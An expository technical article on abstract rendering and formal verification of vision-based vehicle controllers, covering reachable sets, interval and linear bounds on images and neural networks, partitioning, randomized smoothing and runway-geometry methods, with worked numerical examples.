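# Abstract rendering of 3D scene models for verifying vision-based controllers

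## Background: proving a camera-guided vehicle safe

Abstract rendering is a family of methods for computing guaranteed bounds on every image a camera could take from a given set of positions. It is mainly used in formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system never breaks a stated rule, rather than checking the rule on a number of trial runs. Here the systems are drones, cars and aircraft that steer by camera, using a neural network that turns each image into a steering or braking command. Proving that such a vehicle never hits anything requires accounting for every image its network could receive, and a physical camera is hard to represent in a proof. Earlier proofs mostly used a second neural network that imitates the camera. Abstract rendering instead uses an explicit program that computes the image from a 3D description of the scene.

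### The closed loop

The vehicle and its camera form a loop, which Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write in one line:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t))))

Here s(t) is the vehicle's physical state at step t, meaning its position, its speed and whatever else its motion depends on. P is the state-to-image map, the function from that state to the image the camera takes there. C is the neural controller, which turns the image into a command, and f is the vehicle's motion over one time step. (Some vehicles split C in two, with a network that estimates the position from the image and an ordinary control law that acts on the estimate. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, set the loop out that way. The formula covers both.)

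In one of Geng and colleagues' test cases, a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The state consists of the distance d, the speed v and two constants, a brake gain k and a base deceleration a. The controller takes a 96 by 96 pixel greyscale image and outputs a brake command u between 0 and 1. Every tenth of a second, d becomes d − 0.1·v and v becomes v − 0.1·(k·u + a), with v never falling below zero. For example, if d = 7, v = 6.2, k = 9, a = 0.4 and u = 0.5, the next distance is 6.38 and the next speed is 5.71. The proof must show that over twenty steps the car never touches the vehicle and ends no more than 3.5 away from it, for every starting state with d from 6 to 8, v from 6 to 6.4, k from 8 to 10 and a from 0.3 to 0.55.

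The standard way to cover the whole box at once is to compute the reachable set, the set of all states the vehicle can be in after a given number of control steps. Verifiers start with the box, compute a set that contains every state a single step can lead to, and repeat. The exact set usually has too complicated a shape to work with, so they compute a larger, simpler one, often another box. This larger set is sound if it contains every reachable state, even if it also contains states the vehicle never reaches. If the sound set avoids the obstacle at every step, so does every trajectory that starts in the original box.

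For the braking car, the distance after one step lies between 5.36 and 7.4. The speed depends on u, which depends on the image. With no information about the image, u could be anything from 0 to 1, and the next speed could be anything from 4.945 to 6.37. The reachable set would then include a car that never brakes, which hits the obstacle within twenty steps from anywhere in the box, so no proof of safety would be possible. If one could show that every image from the box leads to a brake command between 0.4 and 0.5, the next speed would lie between 5.445 and 6.05, and the calculation could continue. A real camera gives P(s) for only one s at a time, so the proof needs a form of P that accepts a set of states and returns something that covers all the resulting images.

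Why not simply drive the car, or simulate it, from a great many starting states? Because the box holds infinitely many of them, as Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, point out, and a run from one state guarantees nothing about its neighbours. A pixel can change colour abruptly as the camera moves, and a neural network can react sharply to a small change in its input. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey of the field, give simulation its due: it runs on full-scale systems that no verifier can handle, but it comes without guarantees. Road testing has the same gap and costs more. Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, cite an estimate that it would take thirty billion miles of test driving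 to guarantee a fatality rate of one per billion hours. (Sampling is very good at the opposite job. One simulated crash is enough to show that the modelled vehicle is not safe.)

### Two stand-ins for the camera

One substitute for P is a learned generator, a neural network trained on pairs of states and images to produce an image from a state. Connecting it to the controller forms a larger network with only a few inputs, which existing verifiers can handle. Mitra and colleagues note that the guarantee then covers only the images the generator produces. Geng and colleagues use a generator and state that their certificates hold for the loop containing it, not for the real system.

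The other substitute is a renderer, a program that computes the image from a 3D scene description and a camera pose (the camera's position and orientation). Each step is an explicit formula, so one can try to bound it. The resulting guarantee is also about a model, because the real place may differ from the scene file. Geng and colleagues object that geometric models of the camera work well in structured settings such as runways and lanes but struggle elsewhere. That seems fair for shapes that an engineer enters by hand, but less so for the scenes that more recent renderers use, which a computer fits to photographs.

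Other work measures on recorded data how far the network's position estimates differ from the true positions, then proves the vehicle safe for errors of that kind, without modeling the images. According to Peper and colleagues, the weakness of this approach is that a new environment can violate the assumptions drawn from the old data.

### From a point in space to a pixel

Renderers build on the pinhole camera. In a real pinhole camera, light passes through a small hole and falls upside down on a film behind it. Computer graphics places an imaginary film in front of the hole instead, at the same distance, and the image comes out upright. Measure x sideways from the hole, y upwards and z straight ahead. A point at (x, y, z) then lands on the film at

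(l·x/z, l·y/z)

where l is the focal length, the distance from hole to film. The formula is a matter of similar triangles: a point twice as far away lands half as far from the centre.

Habeeb and colleagues describe a camera with a focal length of 35 mm and a film 25.07 mm wide, divided into 1,920 columns of pixels. Suppose the camera is at (1, 5, 110) in a scene, pointing along the negative z-axis, and a corner of an object is at (0, 4, 100). The corner is 1 m to the left of the camera, 1 m below it and 10 m ahead, so its camera coordinates are (−1, −1, 10). Its image lies at 0.035 · (−1)/10 = −0.0035 m on both axes, which is 3.5 mm left of the centre and 3.5 mm below it. A pixel is about 0.013 mm wide, so the corner falls in the 268th column to the left. Moving the camera 1 mm to the right moves the corner to the 269th.

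If the camera can be anywhere up to 10 cm further right and up to half a metre further forward, the corner's x lies between −1.1 and −1 and its z between 9.5 and 10. The corner therefore lands between 3.5 and 4.05 mm left of centre, in columns 268 to 311. Two evaluations of the formula are enough to prove this for infinitely many camera positions. It is harder to do the same at every pixel for whole objects that hide one another.

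### How a scene is stored

What the renderer has to do besides projection depends on how the scene is stored.

A mesh scene consists of coloured triangles, as in most video games. The renderer projects each triangle onto the film and fills the pixels it covers with a mixture of the colours at its corners. Where triangles overlap, only the nearest one is visible.

A Gaussian splat scene consists of coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoidal blobs fitted to photographs, and can contain hundreds of thousands of them. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes each blob by a centre, a covariance matrix (which fixes its shape and size), an opacity and a colour. The renderer flattens every blob into a soft 2D smudge and blends the smudges at each pixel in order of depth.

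A neural radiance field, or NeRF, represents a scene with a neural network that gives the colour and density at each 3D point. To colour a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and sums the network's outputs along it. *UnsOcc* (2026), a paper on predicting which parts of a 3D scene are occupied, notes that NeRFs require a lot of computation, while splats are explicit objects that render in real time.

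### Bounding a neural network over a set of inputs

As with P, we need a range that certainly contains the controller C's output, given a range for each input. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through every operation. If x lies in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], then x + y lies in [5, 11]. Subtraction pairs the lower end of each range with the upper end of the other, so x − y lies in [−1, 5].

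*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) shows where this goes wrong on a toy network for an unmanned aircraft. The network's inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y and a second computes x + y. Each result then passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output, a steering angle, is the first neuron's result minus the second's, and it must not exceed 20.

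Interval arithmetic puts the left neuron in [11, 27] and the right one in [5, 11], so the output lies in [0, 22]. Since 22 is over the limit, this doesn't prove that the output stays within it. But the output can never be 22, because the left neuron reaches 27 only when x = 6 and y = 5, and the right one drops to 5 only when x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that both neurons share the same x and y. This is called the dependency problem.

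The solution is to carry formulas in x and y instead of numbers. Both neurons are positive over the whole input range, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. Substituting the ranges of x and y only at the end gives [6, 16], which proves that the steering angle stays under 20.

A ReLU whose input can be negative or positive is more trouble, because no single linear formula describes it. Change the right neuron to x + y − 8, and call that value w, which lies in [−3, 3]. Linear bound propagation encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines. The upper line joins the curve's end points, (−3, 0) and (3, 3), and has the formula 0.5·w + 1.5. For the lower line, w itself will do. The right neuron enters the output with a minus sign, so the output's upper bound needs the neuron's lower line:

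output ≤ (2x + 3y) − (x + y − 8) = x + 2y + 8 ≤ 24

The upper line gives the lower bound, 1.5x + 2.5y + 2.5, which is at least 11. Interval arithmetic on the same network gives [8, 27]. The range [11, 24] happens to be exact here, but in general the lines only approximate the ReLU, so the range can be too wide. At w = 0, for example, the ReLU outputs 0 while the upper line is at 1.5.

The tool most people use for this is CROWN. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. CROWN bounds each neuron above and below with a line. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its weight, until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear formula, whose largest value over a box of inputs takes one line to calculate. In 2018,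 CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network of over 10,000 neurons.

The method works for any continuous function that can be bounded above and below by straight lines, not only for neural networks. That includes the division by z in the pinhole formula. Between depths of 9.5 and 10, the chord above the curve 1/z and the tangent below it (taken at 9.5) are never more than 0.0003 apart. Li and colleagues use CROWN this way to bound most of the steps of rendering a splat scene, so the same kind of arithmetic can carry bounds from the camera pose to the command.

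Tighter bounds take longer to compute. Geng and colleagues ran several methods on the braking car from the same ten starting boxes and measured the average gap between the bounds on its safety margin. Interval arithmetic gave a gap of 1.96 and took 0.13 seconds per box. A fast variant of linear bound propagation gave 0.62 in under two seconds, and full backward CROWN gave 0.23 in nearly 100 seconds.

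### When the bound does not settle the question

If a sound bound stays within the limit, the property holds for every starting state in the set. If the bound lies wholly beyond the limit, every starting state fails. If it straddles the limit, the result is inconclusive. Geng and colleagues distinguish two causes of an inconclusive result. The set may be loose, meaning that all of its states are safe but the bound is too wide to show it. Or it may be mixed, meaning that it contains both safe and unsafe states, so no method can certify it as a whole, however tight the bound.

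Partitioning helps with both. It splits the set into small cells and bounds each one separately. In the toy network, cutting the range of y into [1, 3] and [3, 5] tightens the bounds from plain interval arithmetic to [2, 16] on one half and [6, 20] on the other. Neither exceeds 20, so the property holds. Partitioning becomes impractical when there are many inputs. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 6.2 million, which is far too many, but a camera pose has only six, three for position and three for orientation. Being able to partition the poses instead of the pixels is perhaps the strongest practical reason for wanting P as a formula.

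Splitting cells does not make up for a crude bound, though. On a pole-balancing task with a four-dimensional starting set, Geng and colleagues gave two methods 800 seconds each and the same rule for halving cells. Interval arithmetic processed 132,689 cells and certified none of the set, while linear bounds processed 14,481 and left 27% undecided. Across their four tasks, on average between 67% and 78% of the excess width came from the image side of the loop (the generator and controller together), and the rest came from the vehicle's motion.

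A verifier can also split the problem inside the network. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) present a system called Neurify in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. It picks a ReLU whose input can take either sign and treats the positive and negative cases as separate problems, neither of which needs the enclosing lines for that neuron. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN that combines linear bounds with this kind of case-splitting, won the field's annual contest in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The contest awards ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown", and it deducts 150 for a wrong verdict.

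A counterexample has to be concrete. When Neurify's solver finds an input that seems to break the rule, the input may be an artefact of the slack between the lines, so Neurify runs the actual network on it. If the network breaks the rule, the rule is disproved; otherwise Neurify splits another neuron and tries again. The standard is higher for a whole vehicle, because a bound on a set of images also admits images that no single camera position produces, and a bad command on one of those doesn't show that the vehicle can crash. In their interval-image work, Habeeb and colleagues trace an apparent collision back to the part of the starting region it would have come from, then run the loop forward again from there, subdividing wherever the network could still output more than one direction. If any piece still reaches the obstacle, they declare the collision real; if none does, it was a false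 alarm.

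## Abstract images: bounding every picture a camera could take

False alarms like these begin with how a verifier describes a set of images. The description, which Li and colleagues call an abstract image, has to be compact enough to pass to the controller network. It is a collection of constraints on pixel values, and it represents every image that satisfies them, whether or not a camera could take it.

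An abstract image is sound if the set of images it represents contains every true image, meaning every image the renderer produces from some pose under consideration. An abstract image that lets every pixel have any colour is sound for every set of poses, but useless. It is difficult to stay sound while excluding as many other images as possible.

### The tightest interval image

The simplest kind of abstract image is the interval image. Habeeb and colleagues give every pixel a range for each of red, green and blue, and the interval image represents all pictures whose colors fall within those ranges.

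Suppose a picture has only two grey pixels, and the camera can produce only the images (0.2, 0.9), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.6). Taking the lowest and highest value of each pixel gives the ranges [0.2, 0.5] and [0.6, 0.9]. These ranges form the tightest possible interval image, because any sound interval image must include all three images and therefore contain these ranges. They also include (0.5, 0.9), which no camera position produces.

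An interval image can be too large for two reasons. First, the verifier may compute wider ranges than necessary, which a better algorithm can fix. Habeeb and colleagues accept some of this excess because finding the tightest ranges directly means computing every possible image, which is infeasible for scenes with many triangles. Second, even the tightest ranges usually admit false images, and no algorithm that outputs plain intervals can exclude them.

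### Keeping the pose in the bounds

Intervals give the range of values a pixel can take, but not which camera positions produce them. Let θ be the camera's position along a track, from 0 to 1, and suppose one pixel has the value p = 0.2 + 0.5·θ and its neighbour q = 0.1 + 0.5·θ. The first pixel is always brighter by 0.1. But the intervals for p and q are [0.2, 0.7] and [0.1, 0.6], which only show that p − q lies between −0.4 and 0.6.

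The alternative is to bound each pixel by two formulas in θ:

A·θ + B ≤ p ≤ A′·θ + B′

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) bound pixels this way for a photo rotated in its own plane by an angle θ, and point out that plain intervals are the special case where both slopes are zero. In the example, the two formulas for each pixel coincide, and subtracting one pixel's formula from the other's gives 0.1. This is the same dependency problem as in the toy aircraft network, one stage earlier, and it has the same solution. Because all the bounds refer to the same θ, a tool such as CROWN can carry them through the network.

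To find lines that are certain to hold, Cohen and colleagues first compute the pixel's value at a handful of angles (beyond ten, more samples brought no major improvement) and fit a line that stays below all of them. The pixel's value could still dip below this line between samples, so they calculate a limit on how fast the gap between the two can change (a Lipschitz constant) and check the gap at the middle of many short stretches of the angle range. Suppose the gap at the middle of a 2° stretch is 0.03 and can change by at most 0.05 per degree. The gap could then fall to −0.02 at the ends, so lowering the line by 0.02 ensures that it doesn't rise above the pixel's value anywhere in that stretch. Applying the largest such correction ensures this for the whole range.

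How tightly the lines bound a pixel depends on how its value changes as the camera moves. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, plot one pixel of a traffic sign that goes from black to white to grey while the camera turns by 10°. Two straight lines around a curve like that also enclose many values the pixel never takes. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses several lines on each side instead, so the bounds can follow the curve more closely.

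Storage also increases, from two numbers per colour value for an interval to fourteen for a pair of lines in all six pose coordinates. For a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is 87 million numbers instead of 12 million.

### An edge that crosses eight pixels

Sharp edges are hard to bound. Suppose a row has eight pixels, each either black (0) or white (1). As the camera moves, a white object slides in from the left, and its edge moves from position 0 to position 8. Each pixel turns white when the edge passes its centre, so the first changes at 0.5, the second at 1.5 and the last at 7.5. There are nine true images, from all black to all white, each with one more white pixel than the one before.

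Every pixel is black in some of these images and white in others, so the tightest interval image gives each pixel the full range [0, 1] and rules out no image. It admits all 2⁸ = 256 black-and-white images and every image with grey pixels.

A small network takes the row as input, subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the right, applies a ReLU to each of the seven differences and adds up the results. On black-and-white images, this counts the places where a white pixel is followed by a black one. For the true images the count is 1, or 0 when the row is all black or all white. Suppose the vehicle brakes when the count reaches 2, because several such places would suggest the stripes of a pedestrian crossing. Proving that the vehicle does not brake requires an upper bound below 2 on the count.

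But the 256 images include one that alternates white and black, starting with white, for which the count is 4. The interval image allows this because it doesn't preserve the constraint that every pixel to the left of a white pixel is also white. A better network verifier would not help, because the network does output 4 on that image. Interval arithmetic gives an even looser bound of 7, because it bounds each of the seven differences separately.

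An abstract image could in principle include that fact. Write the pixels as p₁ to p₈ and require that

1 ≥ p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p₈ ≥ 0

Then no difference is negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and the sum simplifies to p₁ − p₈, which is at most 1. These nine inequalities prove the property in one line, but someone has to find them, and a full-sized colour image has about 19 trillion pairs of values that might be related. Li and colleagues bound every pixel separately and list the lost correlation between neighbouring pixels among their method's limitations.

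Linear bounds in the edge's position e recover part of it. Pixel number i jumps from 0 to 1 at e = i − 0.5. The best line above that jump is e/(i − 0.5), and the best line below it is (e − i + 0.5)/(8.5 − i). Using the lower line for the first pixel and the upper line for the last shows that p₁ − p₈ is never less than −0.07, close to the true minimum of 0. For the fourth and fifth pixels, the same calculation gives only −0.78, hardly better than the −1 from plain intervals. Unfortunately, this network uses the differences between neighbouring pixels.

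### Partitioning the sweep

What does work is to partition the sweep, with a separate interval image for each cell, and check the network on every one.

| Cells | Pixels that can flip, per cell | Black-and-white images admitted, per cell | Largest count on any admitted image | Bound from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 256 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
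| 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Four cells are not enough, because two neighbouring pixels can both be uncertain. The interval image then includes the wrong order, with the left pixel black and the right one white, which adds a second change from white to black. With eight cells, only one pixel is uncertain at a time, so the interval image no longer includes the false black-and-white images.

Even then the proof depends on how the verifier treats the network. Call the uncertain pixel p. Its left neighbour is white and its right neighbour black, so the count is (1 − p) + p, which is always 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gets 2, which is not below the limit. Linear bound propagation cancels the p's and gets 1. (One could also cut the sweep exactly at the eight flips. Each cell would then be an image-invariant region, with a single true image and nothing left to bound.)

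In a real image, an edge may be slightly slanted and run through 1,000 rows of pixels. The rows then flip at different points as the edge moves, with about 1,000 flips for every pixel's width of movement. A cell in which the edge moves only a hundredth of a pixel's width still contains about ten flips. Smaller cells leave fewer pixels uncertain, but a pixel that flips inside a cell keeps its full range however small the cell is.

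Cohen and colleagues measured how partitioning affects verification of a network that classifies handwritten digits, with the image rotated by up to 30° in either direction. With 6° cells, they could prove the classification stable for 86% of the test images. With 1° cells, they could prove it for 98%, which is every image the network classifies correctly. On a similar digit task, Durand and colleagues widened the range of camera yaw without splitting it, and the share of images they could certify fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°.

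Cohen and colleagues' tests suggest that tiny intervals cannot always replace linear bounds. They compared their tool with an older one, FGV, which uses intervals and very fine splitting. On a network for small photographs turned by up to 10°, FGV certified no more than 23% of images, even with cells two millionths of a degree wide and over seven minutes per image. Their own tool certified 65% with 1° cells in about two seconds. The image bounds can't account for the whole difference, because the two tools also carry bounds through the network differently. On networks trained specifically to suit FGV, the older tool matched theirs or was faster.

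Even the six pose coordinates add up: at ten cells each, they make a million cells.

### The pixel gap

Li and colleagues measure how loose an abstract image is by the distance between its upper and lower colours at each pixel. If pixel j has the upper colour uⱼ and the lower colour lⱼ, each a triple of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, then over an image of N pixels

mean pixel gap = (‖u₁ − l₁‖ + … + ‖u_N − l_N‖) / N

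maximum pixel gap = the largest ‖uⱼ − lⱼ‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. If red can vary by 0.2, green by 0.1 and blue by 0.2, the gap is √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.3. The largest possible gap is √(1 + 1 + 1) = √3, or about 1.73, when all three channels run from 0 to 1. So a maximum pixel gap of 1.73 means that at least one pixel is wholly unconstrained.

That is less serious than it sounds, because the mean gap still shrinks. In the eight-pixel row, the maximum gap is 1.73 with either one cell or eight, because some pixel always flips, but the mean gap falls from 1.73 to 0.87, 0.43 and 0.22 as the number of cells doubles. The mean is more informative than the maximum, but neither measures how the pixels constrain one another. Under the nine inequalities that ordered the pixels, each pixel taken alone can still have any value from 0 to 1. Their gaps are therefore as large as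 those of the plain interval image, even though the inequalities are enough to prove the property and the intervals are not.

A large gap may also be real, because colours change when the camera moves a long way. To separate real change from slack, Li and colleagues render 50 sample images in every cell and take the lowest and highest value of each pixel. This sampled range is never wider than the true range, but it can be narrower because the samples may miss extreme values. In the row, sampling only edge positions 3, 4 and 5 would make the first pixel look as if it were always white. The tightest interval image therefore lies between the sampled one and the computed one. For a splat scene of a street of trees, with a camera that moves within a 2 m range, the mean gap was 0.06 from samples and 0.27 from the computed bounds, so the true mean gap is between those two figures.

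### What the neighbouring methods guarantee

Several other techniques give guarantees about changed images and are easily confused with abstract rendering. Sampling is the easiest to distinguish because it shows that the images it finds are possible but guarantees nothing about those it misses.

Most work on verifying neural networks guarantees that the network's answer stays the same throughout a ball of pixel noise around one photo. The ball contains every image in which no pixel differs from the photo by more than a small amount ε. It describes camera motion poorly. Shifting a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes a value from 0 to 1, so ε would have to be 1, and the ball would contain every possible image. An interval image instead gives each pixel its own range, so a patch of clear sky can stay fixed while the pixels along a roofline vary.

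Certificates for 2D transformations, such as the one by Cohen and colleagues, give a deterministic guarantee that the answer stays the same for every rotation, shift, scaling or shearing of one photo within a stated range. But they treat the photo as a flat sheet. When a real camera moves sideways, near things shift more in the image than far ones. With the 35 mm camera from the pinhole example, a 10 cm sideways move shifts a point 10 m away by 27 pixels and a point 100 m away by about 3. Moving the camera can also reveal things that were hidden.

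Durand and colleagues guarantee a network's answer for a range of real 3D camera motions, provided that the camera sees something flat, like a road sign. If the camera only turns on the spot, the scene doesn't have to be flat. A single photo doesn't show what lies beyond its borders, so they have to fill the missing strip with something. On a network for small photographs, with up to 2.5° of yaw, the certified share was 34% with a black strip and 42% with a mirror image of the photo's own edge. A renderer with a full scene description can compute what belongs in the strip.

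*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts from a photo and several altered versions of it, and guarantees the result for every blend of these images. Blends keep the relations between pixels, and they capture the whole range of a brightness or contrast change exactly. For motion, how well they cover the true images depends on which images one supplies. Blending all nine images of the row gives exactly the set with the ordered pixels, but blending only the images with the edge at 2 and at 6 gives a grey smear in the middle and never the true image with the edge at 4.

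Randomized smoothing differs more deeply, because it changes the network. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, take an image classifier and build a new one from it. The new classifier moves the camera at random around its current pose, averages the original network's outputs over the resulting images, and returns the class with the highest average. A small real movement of the camera barely changes that average. If the random movements along one axis follow a bell curve of width σ, the winning class has an average of at least p_A and the runner-up at most p_B, then the answer cannot change for any movement smaller than

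(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.1 m, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this comes to 0.128 m. Nobody can compute the averages exactly, so Hu and colleagues estimate them from 1,000 random movements per test image, with 99% confidence. In a simulated room, this certified a correct answer for 81.7% of test images under any movement of up to 10 cm forwards or backwards.

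With high probability, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer throughout the range. This guarantee does not apply to the original network, and it does not bound the images themselves. The chance of error is a smaller problem than the change of network, since reducing it only slightly weakens the bound. If all 1,000 samples agree, one can conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99.5% of random movements give that answer, and with a one-in-a-billion chance of error that at least 97.9% do. But a vehicle that used the smoothed classifier would need images from poses other than its camera's own for every decision.

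*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of that rendering by adding random noise to the pixels instead. The method accounts for camera motion by dividing it into intervals so narrow that, within each one, every pixel always equals its value at one of the two ends. This needs about 30% of the rendered frames and certifies about 80% of the images. The guarantee is still probabilistic and concerns a smoothed network.

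*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that a probabilistic certificate is not good enough where safety is at stake, because it can be wrong, and extends deterministic network verification to camera motion instead. However, such tools have only had to handle small ranges of camera motion. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark built from the same simulated room, with images of only 32 by 56 pixels and networks of four and six convolutional layers. A typical range is a hundredth of a millimetre of camera movement, or 0.00025° of rotation.

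## Bounding images of simple known shapes with projective geometry

A range of a hundredth of a millimetre of camera movement is too small for an aircraft on approach, which moves metres between images. Much larger ranges are manageable when the only relevant object in view is flat and has known dimensions, such as a runway, a traffic sign or a painted marker. The pinhole formula gives the position of each corner in the image, and straight edges stay straight, so a few projected points determine the object's whole image.

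### A camera written as a neural network

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, used this to verify a network that lands an aircraft by camera. They model the runway as two line segments, its left and right borders, which are 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. The camera produces a black-and-white image in which a pixel is 1 if a border passes through it and 0 otherwise. Four numbers describe the aircraft: its position along the runway, its position across it, its altitude and its pitch (how far the nose points up or down).

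Santa Cruz and Shoukry rewrite the camera as a neural network and place it in front of the controller, so that an ordinary network verifier can handle both at once. A ReLU network can only compute piecewise-linear functions, but the pinhole formula divides by depth. Their network therefore takes as input the image coordinates of a border's two end points, (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), rather than the aircraft's position. The division happens outside the network, in the conversion from position to end points. They state that this conversion is one-to-one, so a proof in end-point coordinates carries over to positions.

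The network still has to compute which pixels the border between the two end points crosses. It tests the border against each of a pixel's four sides. Two segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. A standard formula gives each end a number whose sign shows which side of the other segment it lies on. Suppose the border runs from (1, 1) to (4, 3) and one side of a pixel runs from (2, 2) to (3, 2). The border's ends get −1 and 1 relative to the pixel side, and the pixel side's ends get 1 and −1 relative to the border. The signs differ in both pairs, so the segments cross, at (2.5, 2).

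ReLUs can check whether two numbers p and q have the same sign, because |p| + |q| − |p + q| is zero when the signs match and positive when they differ, and |p| is ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p). The signed numbers are linear in the end points except for one term, a₁b₂ − b₁a₂, which the network receives as a fifth input. The pixel's location fixes every weight, so the network needs no training. An image of q by q pixels requires 68·q² neurons per border.

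The construction is not quite exact, because a ReLU network's output is continuous while a black-and-white pixel switches from 0 to 1. The network's pixel value instead grows from zero as the border moves across the pixel's side, so the network matches the camera only in identifying which pixels the border crosses. If a verifier bounds the fifth input independently of the others, it also covers input combinations that no aircraft position produces, so the bounds remain sound but are looser.

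Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested this on images of 16 by 16 pixels. The two borders need 34,816 camera neurons, while the controller has 256. They divided the space of end-point coordinates into 4,096 cubes, each one pixel wide. They used a model of the aircraft's motion to calculate how far the controller's command could stray from its value at a cube's centre without the aircraft reaching a forbidden state within twenty steps, or two seconds of flight. Each run took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds. They then used a verifier to check, cube by cube, that the command stayed within that margin, and found the controller safe. Each cube took 76 seconds on average, so all 4,096 would take about 86 hours.

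This was an important step because the guarantee relies on geometry rather than a learned model of the camera. But it covers only a 256-pixel image of two lines, with no threshold stripes, grass, lights or sensor noise. The paper lists the lack of noise and the growth in camera neurons with pixel count among its limitations. A 640 by 480 image would need about 42 million camera neurons.

### The pixels one corner can reach

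The cubes in NNLander-VeriF are ranges of pixel coordinates, but an engineer would rather start from ranges of positions. Here is how to convert positions to pixel coordinates for one corner of the runway.

Take a camera with 200 by 200 pixels and a focal length of 250 pixel widths, whose image centre is at column 100 and row 100. The aircraft flies level, 50 m above the ground, somewhere between 400 and 500 m short of the runway and up to 5 m to either side of its centreline. The near left corner is 20 m left of the centreline, so it is between 15 and 25 m to the left of the camera. Call that sideways distance x and the distance ahead z. The corner then appears at

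column = 100 − 250·x/z

row = 100 + 250·50/z

The leftmost column occurs when x is largest and z is smallest, which gives 100 − 250·25/400 ≈ 84.4. The rightmost occurs at x = 15 and z = 500, which gives 92.5. The row ranges from 125 (at 500 m) to 131.25 (at 400 m). The ranges are exact because the corner reaches all of these extremes, and computing them took four evaluations.

Together the ranges form a rectangle of pixels, from column 84 to 92 and row 125 to 131. The corner can't reach all of it, because its row and column depend on the same z. At 500 m its column can only be between 87.5 and 92.5, and at 400 m between 84.4 and 90.6. The reachable patch is a slanted quadrilateral with about 70% of the rectangle's area.

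The loss is worse with two corners. The near right corner lies between columns 107.5 and 115.6, so the two corners' ranges would allow the near end of the runway to be 15 to 31 pixels wide. Its true width is 250·40/z, which is between 20 and 25 pixels. This is the dependency problem again, and partitioning reduces it. Halving both the distance range and the sideways range gives four cells, and in each one the left corner's range spans at most 4.5 columns instead of 8.1.

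The runway's borders matter as much as its corners. The image row 15 pixels below the centre shows the ground 833 m ahead, which is on the runway for every camera position in the set. The left border crosses that row between columns 92.5 and 95.5, and the right border between 104.5 and 107.5. If the runway is solid white on black, columns 96 to 103 are certainly white, the four columns on each side of them are uncertain, and the other 184 are certainly black. So a set of positions 100 m long and 10 m wide leaves only eight pixels uncertain in that row.

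### Picking the runway out of a cluttered picture

Real images contain more than a runway. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses the same runway model to build an in-flight filter rather than to check a finished controller.

The method divides the possible states into cells. For each cell, it computes ahead of time a mask of all the pixels that the runway could touch when seen from anywhere in that cell. In flight, it applies each mask to the camera image, blanking out everything outside the mask. It then uses the Hough transform, which describes a line by its angle and its distance from the image's origin, to check whether the remaining pixels form a line within the ranges that the cell allows. The aircraft is in the cell that passes this check.

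An ordinary, unverified network then estimates the aircraft's position from the masked image. If the estimate lies inside the cell, the system keeps it, and otherwise it uses the cell's centre. Either way the error is at most

4·L·δ

where δ is half the width of a cell, measured in the image coordinates of the end points. Two points in the same cell differ by at most 2δ in each of four coordinates, so the straight-line distance between them is at most √4·2δ = 4δ. L is the largest factor by which the conversion from image coordinates back to positions can stretch a distance. It can be large. In the worked example, one row of pixels corresponds to 13 m of distance when the aircraft is 400 m away and to 20 m when it is 500 m away.

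The guarantee assumes that nothing else in the picture looks like a runway and that no clutter falls on the pixels the runway could occupy from the true cell. The second assumption seems hard to ensure outdoors, where a vehicle, a shadow or another painted line can easily lie next to a border. Smaller cells make it easier to meet because their masks are narrower, but more cells are then needed.

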